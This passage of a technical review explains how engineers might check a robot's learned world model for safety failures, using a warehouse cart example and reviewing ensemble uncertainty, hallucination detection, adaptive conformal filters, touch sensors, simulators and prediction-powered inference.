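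UNISafe's ensemble is a set of additional networks that predict the next latent from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and the uncertainty u measures how much these distributions disagree:

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose an ensemble of two networks has to predict whether the worker stays put or steps out. If both networks give each outcome a probability of 50%, averaging them changes nothing and u = 0. The outcome is uncertain, but the networks agree about how uncertain it is. If one is certain that the worker stays and the other is certain that the worker steps out, u = log 2 ≈ 0.69. If both are certain that the worker stays, u is zero again, whether or not they are right.

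UNISafe then changes the rating that the value function learns from:

new rating = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The rating is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. The value function therefore learns to avoid both known failures and transitions for which the ensemble disagrees.

The researchers choose ε using conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from held-out data. They compute u at each step of the held-out recorded trajectories and give each trajectory a score that only a small share of its steps exceed. With 99 trajectories and an allowance of 5%, ε is the 95th smallest score. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the recordings, it has at most a 5% chance of scoring above ε.

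This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but not how often a wrong prediction stays below the threshold, because the calibration uses no wrong predictions. Mootz and colleagues could limit misses in their maze because they set their threshold with hundreds of recorded hazards, but the cart's operator has no such set of recorded hazards involving people. When the UNISafe researchers raised the threshold ε by 0.3 in the car experiment, the share of unsafe states rated safe rose from 5% to 57%.

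They also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall. The table gives the results over 1,000 random starting positions. The plain filter is the one from Nakamura and colleagues. The success-only filter was trained on data without any failures and treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous. The filter in the last row uses a simpler measure than u, the variance of the ensemble's predictions.

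| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Success-only filter | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented about a third of the failures that remained with the plain filter, but it intervened five times as often. If a similar check removed the same proportion of the cart's missed harms, 136 of the 204 would remain. The comparison is rough because a filter that intervenes earlier also changes which situations the robot gets into. The success-only filter is a closer match for the cart, whose recordings contain no collisions with people. It reduced failures from 41% to 28%, which is useful but far from the result with the simulated car, where almost everything outside the training data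 was dangerous.

The researchers acknowledge that a world model can also be wrong about familiar transitions. The cart's recordings contain many slow, uneventful passes by half-hidden workers, so the ensemble's members would probably all predict that another slow pass will be uneventful. If the worker steps out this time, UNISafe will give no warning. It is more likely to warn about a fast, close pass, because the recordings rarely show one by a half-hidden worker.

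### Finding the impossible part of a prediction

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, learn directly from recorded transitions which latents can follow each other. They split the probability of a predicted latent into two factors:

p(ẑ | z, a) ∝ p(ẑ | z) × p(a | z, ẑ).

The factor p(ẑ | z) measures whether any action could lead from z to ẑ, and p(a | z, ẑ) measures whether a is the action that would do so.

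To estimate whether a latent is reachable, the researchers add random noise to real next latents and train a network to compute the direction back towards likely ones. When they apply this network to the world model's prediction, the length of the correction measures how implausible the prediction is. The world model, DINO-WM, divides each latent into 196 patches that correspond to parts of the image, so the correction in each patch also shows where in the image the error is.

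The network never trains on the world model's predictions, so it cannot learn the model's characteristic mistakes from them. This makes it more independent than a second head. But it uses the same encoder and, in the cart's case, would learn from the same kind of recordings.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, and counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as hallucinations. The method separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze. It found the faulty patches with average precisions of 0.71 and 0.87, compared with 0.50 for random guessing, and kept finding them in long rollouts. Its suggested corrections reduced the error of a single prediction by only 6.4% and 3.0%, although almost every prediction improved a little.

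The check on actions didn't work at all, with an AUROC of 0.49. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the world model receives the action as input, so even its hallucinations usually look consistent with that action. Yet Tian and colleagues greatly improved planning on Wall with a similar check. The results probably differ because Alrasheed and colleagues tested actions from held-out recordings, whereas Tian's planner searched for action sequences that exploited the model's faults.

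If a worker vanished in the middle of the aisle, this method might detect the error and point to the right part of the image, because no action by the cart could make a person disappear. But it cannot detect a prediction that is possible but wrong. A rollout in which the worker steps back behind the shelf is a valid future, even if the real worker steps forward. Alrasheed and colleagues recognise this limit and expect that no correction method can remove such errors.

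Correcting a rollout could even hide a danger, because the correction moves an implausible latent towards a more likely one. If the worker has half faded from the rollout, the more likely latent might represent an empty aisle. The corrected rollout would look more plausible, but a contact head would have no trace of the worker to detect. For harm labels, it would be safer to use the method only to flag rollouts.

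### Rollouts that drift back to familiar situations

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested ensemble disagreement in recurrent world models, a common design that carries a summary of the past from step to step. They used four simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a walking figure. In three of them, they compared familiar starting states with unlikely but physically possible ones, such as the walking figure lying on its back. The world model received three observations, then predicted the rest of a 50-step rollout without any more.

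The researchers trained a head to decode the body's position from the latents, then ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the decoded positions were from the true ones. They also measured how much five separate predictors disagreed at each step. In rollouts from unlikely states, disagreement started high but soon fell to about the level of ordinary rollouts. The error in the body's position stayed larger than in ordinary rollouts and kept growing.

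Berger and colleagues explain this by showing that the rollouts drift towards latents that were common in training. The predictors were trained on plenty of data there, so their predictions of what comes next agree. This agreement may be justified for the imagined situation, but the real robot is in a different one. In contrast, a model that predicted physical quantities without learned latents became unstable in unfamiliar situations, and its uncertainty stayed high.

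The drift also made the predictions too optimistic. Berger and colleagues compared the predicted reward at each step with the simulator's reward for the same actions. Rollouts without new observations consistently overestimated the reward, while latents that received observations predicted it accurately. The overestimates probably arose because the agents had mostly practised successful behaviour, so the familiar latents were also the rewarding ones. The cart's familiar latents represent uneventful passes, so the same drift would turn dangerous rollouts into harmless ones.

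Ensemble disagreement could still work as a warning despite these results, because it was high at the start. UNISafe's value function depends on the lowest rating in a rollout, so a single early alarm would count even if the later steps looked normal, whereas an average over the whole rollout could hide it. But a walker on its back is an extreme starting state, and a more ordinary sight, such as a worker half behind a warehouse shelf, might not cause any disagreement.

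*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) argues more generally that existing measures of uncertainty are computed from the prediction, so they stay low for exactly the situations missing from the model's experience. In its tests on four types of world model, 17 earlier measures hardly responded when the environment changed, or moved in the wrong direction. The paper's own method learns a level of uncertainty from experience, attaches it to each predicted state, and lets it accumulate over the rollout. It detected a changed environment after receiving observations from that environment.

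*Reading the Room* (2026) found a comparable signal in the internal state of recurrent world models. It works like a count of recent steps with large prediction errors, with older errors counting less. In one test, it moved in the opposite direction from ensemble disagreement. It could warn the cart if the worker has just moved unexpectedly, but if the worker has stood still until now, there are no recent errors to count.

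### Why the studies reach different results

The table compares four studies of how well a signal tracks prediction error. The correlations are rank correlations, given as sizes.

| Study | What the model predicts | Test situations | Length | Error measured in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang | Image latents | Held-out data from training tasks | 24 frames | Pixels | About 0.80 |
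| Singh | Joint and body readings | Recorded walking | 100 steps | The same readings | 0.90 |
| Vakalis | Image features | A trained agent's actions | 5 steps | Image features | 0.68 |
| Vakalis | Image features | Random actions | 5 steps | Image features | 0.03 |
| Berger and colleagues | Image latents | Familiar and extreme starting states | 50 steps | Body positions | Disagreement falls while error grows |

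The clearest explanation is the familiarity of the test situations. Vakalis used the same five models in both rows and changed only the kind of situation. Disagreement ranked the errors fairly well when the actions came from a trained agent, but no better than chance when the actions were random. In further tests, the ranking got worse as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from the training data. For the cart, a signal that works well on ordinary passes could therefore fail on the unusual action sequences a planner finds.

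The type of model also matters. Singh's correlation of 0.90 comes from a model that predicts physical readings, whose rollouts may be less likely to drift into a familiar but wrong scene. Singh also couldn't rule out that the model had trained on the test episodes.

The studies also measure different kinds of error, and a small error in the latents can correspond to a large one in the warehouse. In another experiment, Vakalis examined how three LeWorldModel checkpoints predicted the effect of short pushes on a simulated runner. The predicted change in the whole latent pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. But the part of the change that encoded the runner's speed was almost unrelated to the true effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The speed predictions were worse than assuming the pushes had no effect. This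 severe failure didn't appear in five models of another type, and on a second task it appeared in only one of three. A worker's elbow is a small part of the cart's camera frame, so a signal that correlates well with the total error could still miss an error in predicting the elbow.

Rollout length probably contributes less. The cart's ten-step rollouts have less time to drift than the 50-step rollouts in Berger's experiments, but Vakalis found almost no correlation after only five steps with random actions.

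Even a signal that ranks errors correctly can underestimate their size. In Singh's tests of the four-legged robot's model, disagreement would have to be multiplied by 6.6 to match the errors after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. A threshold that works for the cart's first step could therefore be much too lenient for its tenth. Singh found that a separate correction for each rollout length fixed the estimates of typical errors but still underestimated the largest errors, which matter most for safety.

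An adjustment that improves a signal for one world model may not help with another. Vakalis combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data, which slightly improved the ranking of errors in one type of model. The same formula lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.76 in a second type and from 0.42 to 0.39 in a third. The cart's engineers would have to retest any such formula after replacing their world model.

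A reliable ranking is still useful for deciding what to measure. If engineers can stage only 100 passes with a dummy in place of the worker, they could choose the ones on which the predictions disagree most. But they should also stage some with low disagreement, because otherwise they would not find harms that all the predictions miss.

### Information that the encoder has discarded

A signal computed only from latents can't detect encoding loss. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, scenes with different block positions got nearly the same latent. If two scenes get exactly the same latent, each ensemble member, safety value and reachability network that takes only the latent and the action as input will give the same output for both scenes under the same action. Adding more such networks doesn't help, however they are trained.

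Comparing the decoded picture with the camera frame can help, because the frame may contain what the latent lacks. If the encoder discards the worker's elbow, the decoder can't reliably restore it, and the two pictures will differ there. The difference may cover only a few dozen pixels, so the average difference over the whole image would hardly change, and engineers would have to compare the pictures region by region. They can only do this for the current moment, because the camera hasn't yet recorded the next two seconds.

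## Checks that draw on measured outcomes

Two seconds after a rollout begins, the cart's camera has recorded what happened, and engineers can compare the prediction with the recording. This can expose an error that every member of an ensemble makes, because the new frames come from the warehouse. But a check that uses measurements may still depend on parts of the model. Comparing latents relies on the model's encoder. A separate sensor avoids the encoder, and a conventional simulator also replaces the learned dynamics. Measuring the outcomes of a random sample of actions uses no part of the model, but it takes the most work and requires somebody to carry out dangerous actions.

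### Comparing each prediction with the next observation

Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* adds such a comparison to the safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues. At each step t, the filter does the following:

1. It encodes the new camera frame and computes the error eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖, the distance between the encoded latent and the latent that the world model predicted for this moment.
2. It uses the errors so far to set a radius for the next prediction.
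3. It predicts the next latent under the proposed action, then searches within the radius around that prediction for the latent with the lowest safety value V.
4. It compares this lowest value with the original filter's threshold to decide whether to replace the action.

While predictions are accurate, the radius stays small and the filter behaves almost like the original. After large errors, the search extends to latents farther from the prediction, some of which may represent a collision.

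To set the radius, Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference. Let α be the share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius, which is 0.2 in their robot-arm experiments. The radius for the next step is roughly the value that a share αₜ₊₁ of the past errors exceed, where

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded its radius and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the radius. Any other step raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

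Over T steps, this update keeps the share of misses within (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT) of α for any sequence of errors. With these settings, the margin is 17/T, which is 0.17 after 100 steps. After the cart's ten steps it is 1.7, and since the share of misses can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't limit the misses in a single pass.

The filter also caps the radius, because a search too far from the prediction could reach latents that represent no possible scene. For the simulated arm, Cao and Bansal chose the cap using 100 recorded trajectories. If a new trajectory of T steps comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that the error exceeds the capped radius on no more than a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps, which is 47 steps out of 100. The settings for their real robot were looser, giving at least a 75% chance that this fraction is no more than 0.45 + 17/T.

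This guarantee limits how often the prediction is badly wrong, but it doesn't limit harm, because the cart could hit the worker during one of the errors the guarantee allows. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method gives no formal safety guarantee and that the filter's interventions can produce trajectories unlike those used to set the cap.

The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. In the slippery-floor test described earlier, the error rose as soon as the simulated car entered the slippery area. The filter widened its search and steered the car away from the obstacle it had hit with the other filters.

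In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one example, the plain filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the adaptive filter acted early enough for the arm to finish the task. The adaptive filter had the fewest failures of any filter when conditions matched training. Cao and Bansal then made the predictions systematically wrong by changing the length of the model's time step or delaying the camera images. The adaptive filter still completed the most tasks. UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar predictions as dangerous, failed less often but frequently left the arm stuck.

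The team also replayed recorded motions on a real arm, which used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They tested four filters in three conditions, with 20 successful and 20 failed motions for each filter in each condition, or 480 runs in total. When conditions matched training, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late (two-thirds of a second), the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

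This check needs no additional sensor, and on the real arm each step took about 40 milliseconds instead of 18. But it relies on the model's encoder, so it can't reveal a worker whom the encoder discards. The encoder also takes the predicted latent as input. If the encoder gives that prediction too much weight, a rollout that has lost the worker could pull the encoded latent towards an empty aisle, and the measured error would be too small.

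The safety value V also comes from the world model's rollouts. For the vase task, 1,286 of the 3,000 training trajectories were failures, so V had many examples of danger. If the cart's V has never learned to recognise a collision with a person, even a wide search may find no latent that V rates as dangerous.

The filter also reacts only after a prediction has failed. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart travels 30 centimetres in one step, which may be the distance it needed to brake. Engineers can use the logged errors to find situations where the model often fails, and discard the decoded labels from rollouts that start there. But the camera records only the outcomes of actions the cart took, so the logs contain no outcomes for the sequences it rejected.

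A world model's errors on the actions a robot usually takes can be a poor guide to its errors on other actions. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this on 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm, using a fixed version of the world model DINO-WM. They set an error limit from one sample of transitions that should cover 90% of predictions. When that sample favoured small movements and the test sample favoured large ones, the limit covered only 55%, because the same model made larger errors on larger movements of the same robot.

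Mittal and Gupta weighted each transition by how much more common it was in the test sample than in the first, which restored the coverage to about 91%. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 20, so a few transitions dominated the result, and 500 draws carried as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. The cart's engineers could use such weights to get error limits for the fast passes that a planner prefers, but only if the recordings include some fast passes. The method also assumes that an action in a given state has the same effects as before, which is false on a newly slippery floor.

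### Sensors that the world model doesn't use

A separate sensor can detect things that the encoder has discarded or the camera never recorded. For example, a camera often can't distinguish a light touch from a narrow gap. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) compared a world model that used only camera images with one that also used touch sensors in the robot's fingertips. In one test, the robot made a wiping motion just above a cloth. The real cloth stayed still, but in the camera-only model's rollout it moved with the hand.

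Across five tasks, the researchers compared the predicted paths of points on the objects with the real paths. Touch reduced the error by about 33% for objects that moved and by about 29% for objects that should have stayed still. The second figure is an average of results that varied widely, from a 66% reduction for the cloth to a statistically insignificant increase in a task where the robot scribbled with a marker.

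Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *FeelWorld* that camera-only predictions get worse around changes in contact, which are the moments that matter most for a contact label. They used three tasks, including plugging in a USB connector. The image error of a camera-only model was 0.089 while the robot moved freely and 0.127 when contact changed. For a model that also used touch, the errors were 0.046 and 0.055.

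They also trained a small head to detect contact from the camera encoder's latents. Its estimate of when contact began was off by an average of 1.17 frames, or about a fifth of a second. The error was 0.44 frames with features from the model that used touch. A contact head for the cart could be similarly late, even on encoded latents.

Even with touch, FeelWorld missed 15% of the frames in which the robot's grip slipped. Its overall accuracy for slip was 99.7%, but only 0.93% of the frames contained a slip, so a head that never predicted slip would have reached 99.1%. Ma and colleagues could count the misses because the touch sensor's software had recorded when the grip slipped.

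Both of these world models predict future touch as well as future images. Predicted touch can't serve as a check because it comes from the model too, so engineers need the reading from the physical sensor. If the worker disappears from a rollout, the predicted bumper signal will probably show no contact either, and their agreement is only evidence that the rollout is internally consistent.

Huang, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *ViTacWorld*, compared rollouts that include predicted touch with real trials. They tested three versions of a robot's control program on four tasks, with 50 real trials for each combination, and ran an imagined trial from the starting point of each real one. A person judged all 600 pairs by the same criteria. The imagined trials ranked the three versions correctly on every task, but their success rates were 9 points too low on average, and one was off by 26 points.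 This model predicted too many failures, the opposite of the optimism that Yang and colleagues measured. As with the earlier comparisons of control programs, these rates don't show whether each imagined trial had the same outcome as its real counterpart.

For the cart, a laser scanner could give an earlier warning than the bumper switch. If the rollout shows empty floor one metre ahead and the scanner then records an object there, the prediction was wrong, regardless of what the encoder retains. The switch measures harm more directly, but only after the cart has hit something.

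A scanner shares no learned parts with the world model, but it costs money and can have the same blind spots as the camera. If engineers mount the scanner next to the camera, the shelf will block both, so they might place it at the end of the shelf instead. A scanner that sweeps at knee height would miss a worker's foot. No sensor on the cart can measure what would have happened if the cart had acted differently.

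### Replaying actions in a conventional simulator

A conventional simulator can carry out any action sequence, including one that causes a collision with a worker. Engineers recreate the scene, replay the sequence and compare the result with the decoded label.

*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) describes this procedure for RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. The researchers choose 200 starting situations for each control program and run the same actions in RoboTwin and in a world model. RoboTwin determines success from its stored state, while a vision-language model judges success from the world model's generated video. Because the trials are paired, engineers can see which outcomes the world model gets wrong as well as compare overall success rates.

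A similar comparison in *DreamTrue* (2026) used 240 action sequences from four control programs, with people judging the videos. The baseline world model often completed grasps that had failed in RoboTwin. Its predicted success rates roughly followed the line 0.919s + 0.087, where s is the rate in RoboTwin, so a program that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. For the paper's own model, the line was 1.032s − 0.009, and the average error in the success rates was 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline. Its overall bias was only 0.4 points, so errors in different directions mostly cancelled out.

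A conventional simulator's errors have different causes from a world model's, since a simulated worker can't fade from the scene. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simulator may use the wrong friction or contact physics, and that its lighting and textures may differ from the real ones. Soft objects, wiping and peeling also remain difficult to simulate faithfully, according to Huang and colleagues. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the cart will brake too well in every replay. There is little reason to expect that error to hide the same collisions that a world model misses when it loses half-hidden workers.

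The simulator and the world model can still share errors. A world model that learned from the simulator's footage, like ReSim, may have learned the simulator's wrong friction too. Both may also be wrong about people, because simulated workers do only what somebody programmed or what they learned from recordings. If the cart's engineers base the simulated workers on their uneventful recordings, they will never step out from behind a shelf, and the simulator, like the world model, will show a close pass as harmless. The engineers can instead make the simulated workers step out at various moments, which can show whether the cart would hit them but not how often real workers step out.

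The evidence on how well simulators predict real outcomes is mixed. *PolaRiS* (2025) paired six real scenes with simulated copies and ran each control program 20 times in every real scene. The simulator ranked the programs accurately. But according to *AnyRank* (2026), existing simulators and video world models predict real performance only weakly when the starting conditions are numerous and diverse. One likely reason is that a team can copy six scenes carefully, while the operator of a busy warehouse that changes every hour would have to keep updating its copy. The simulator also can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to build into it, such as a loose strap that catches on the cart and pulls a worker over.

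### Combining a few measured outcomes with many labels

The remaining option is to carry out a random sample of actions in the real world and record the results. *Physical AI* concludes that predictive evaluation has to be validated this way because it inherits the errors of both the world model and the judge. This can take considerable work. One study the monograph describes used more than 1,600 real trials to check a video model's assessments of eight control programs.

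Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of measurements needed to estimate an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and a few reliable measurements. Suppose engineers want to know the share of action sequences that would cause harm. They have decoded labels for N sequences. For another n sequences, drawn at random from the same situations, they have both the label and the measured outcome. Write f for the label and Y for the outcome, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate is

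(average of f over the N sequences) − (average of f − Y over the n measured sequences).

The second average estimates how much the labels overstate or understate harm, and subtracting it removes that bias. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 √( Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N ).

Without the labels, engineers would use the average of the measured outcomes, with a half-width of 1.96 √(Var(Y)/n).

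In the earlier example of 10,000 sequences, the labels mark 4.83% as harmful and the true rate is 5%, even though 391 labels are wrong. Suppose engineers draw 500 more sequences from the same situations and carry them out with a dummy in place of the worker. On average, 25 would end in harm. The labels would typically flag 15 of those 25, along with 9 harmless sequences, for a total of 24. This undercounts harm by 1 sequence in 500, or 0.2 percentage points. Adding that to the original 4.83% gives a corrected estimate of 5.03%.

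The variance of Y is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The variance of f − Y is about 0.0391, since the label and the outcome differ for 3.91% of the sequences. Using the labels therefore reduces the half-width only from 1.9 points to 1.8.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, get more out of poor labels by giving them less weight. Their estimate of an average is

(average of Y over the n sequences) + w × (average of f over the N sequences − average of f over the n sequences).

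Setting w = 1 gives the original method, and setting w = 0 leaves the labels out. The best weight is Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f)), which is 0.56 in this example. The table compares the methods, and its last column gives the number of measured outcomes needed for the same precision without labels.

| Method, with 500 measured outcomes | Half-width | Equivalent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 1.9 points | 500 |
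| Original method | 1.8 points | 574 |
| Weighted labels | 1.6 points | 738 |
| Original method, if every label were correct | 0.4 points | 10,000 |

Generating more labels would add little. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of labels, the share of measurements saved equals the squared correlation between labels and outcomes, which here is 0.58², or about 34%. To save more, engineers would need labels that correlate more strongly with outcomes.

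Results from robotics follow the same pattern. Badithela and colleagues combined 60 pairs of real and simulated trials with hundreds more simulations to estimate how well a robot arm handles different objects. In one test, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. With a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. When they left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a version of the same estimator for robot manipulation because a few real trials leave too much uncertainty.

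Almost perfect predictions can reduce the number of real samples needed much further. *Sim2Val* (2025) rebuilt recorded driving scenes in a simulator and compared real and simulated values of measures such as the closest distance to another vehicle. At junctions, the two values of that distance had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 real samples combined with the simulator gave the same precision as 807 without it. Unlike a decoded harm label, which has to predict a future drive, the simulator reconstructs drives that have already happened.

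This check works however bad the world model is, provided that the measured sample is random and wasn't used to produce the labels. Engineers who retrain the model on measured failures therefore need new failures to test it. When Xu and colleagues retrained their model on failures, the share of failures it detected late in an episode, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, rose from 53% to 70%. But they tested it on episodes that were also in the training data, so they caution that the result doesn't show how the model would perform on new episodes.

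The correction improves only the estimate of the overall rate. The 391 wrong labels stay wrong, and a reporter trained on these labels would still miss 204 harms. The estimate also applies only to sequences selected in the same way as the sample, so measuring randomly chosen passes would not reveal the much higher risk from a planner that favours fast passes.

Measured outcomes can also show whether another check catches the harms that the labels miss. About 10 of the 500 measured sequences would be missed harms. If the other check also missed 4 of these 10, its true miss rate on such harms could be from about 12% to 74%. Engineers can collect missed harms much faster by sampling where they expect to find them. In the earlier planner example, 204 of the 694 fast sequences that the reporter permits are harmful, so measuring a random 35 of those 694 would uncover about 10 missed harms. To estimate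 the overall rate from such a sample, engineers would also have to measure some of the slower sequences and weight each group by its size.

Rare harms are much harder to measure. If one sequence in 1,000 causes harm, there is a 61% chance that 500 measured sequences include none. If the labels for those 500 are all "harmless" too, f − Y is zero every time, and the formula above gives zero uncertainty from the measured sample. The interval would then be far too narrow. Badithela and colleagues avoid this problem by using wider intervals that remain valid for small samples. With 95% confidence, 500 harmless outcomes in a row rule out only risks above about 0.6%.

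### When nobody can carry out the action

The 500 tests in the example would produce about 25 collisions, which is acceptable only because the cart hits a dummy. *RoboWorld* lists safety, hardware, human supervision and site access as constraints on testing robots in the real world. Engineers will have fewer measured outcomes for more severe harms. A simulator can generate the missing cases, but confirming that it simulates them correctly would require the same dangerous measurements.

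Engineers therefore have to use substitutes, such as dummies, test tracks, low speeds and past incidents. Each differs from the real case in ways that can affect both the outcome and the label's accuracy. A dummy on a rail follows the same path every time and can't jump out of the way. The encoder may also represent it differently from a person, perhaps as a pallet, so the labels could be more or less accurate for dummies than for workers. An empty test track also has no people carrying boxes or looking at phones.

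Low speeds make collisions less dangerous but also less likely. A cart that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 13 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second and 113 centimetres from 1.5. If the worker steps out half a metre ahead, the cart stops in time only at the lower speed. Engineers can calculate this difference from the formula for braking distance, but they have no such formula for how a worker reacts to a faster cart or how the world model's errors change with speed.

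Reports of past incidents describe real injuries to people, but few include a recording of what the camera showed and which actions the machine took. Lai and colleagues added safety guidance to their sources partly because many common risks go unreported. Incident reports also leave out cases where the same action caused no harm, so they can show how a harm happens but not how likely it is.

To apply results from a substitute to the real case, engineers have to assume that the labels make similar errors in both. They can test part of this assumption safely. For instance, volunteers could walk past the end of the shelf while the cart stays at least two metres away, and a dummy could then repeat their paths. Engineers would compare the predicted distances with those from a laser scanner. If the errors are similar, engineers have more reason to rely on the dummy for closer passes, although the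 errors could still differ there. If the rollouts track the dummy correctly but lose the volunteers, a low rate of missed collisions with the dummy is no evidence that the rate would be low with a worker.
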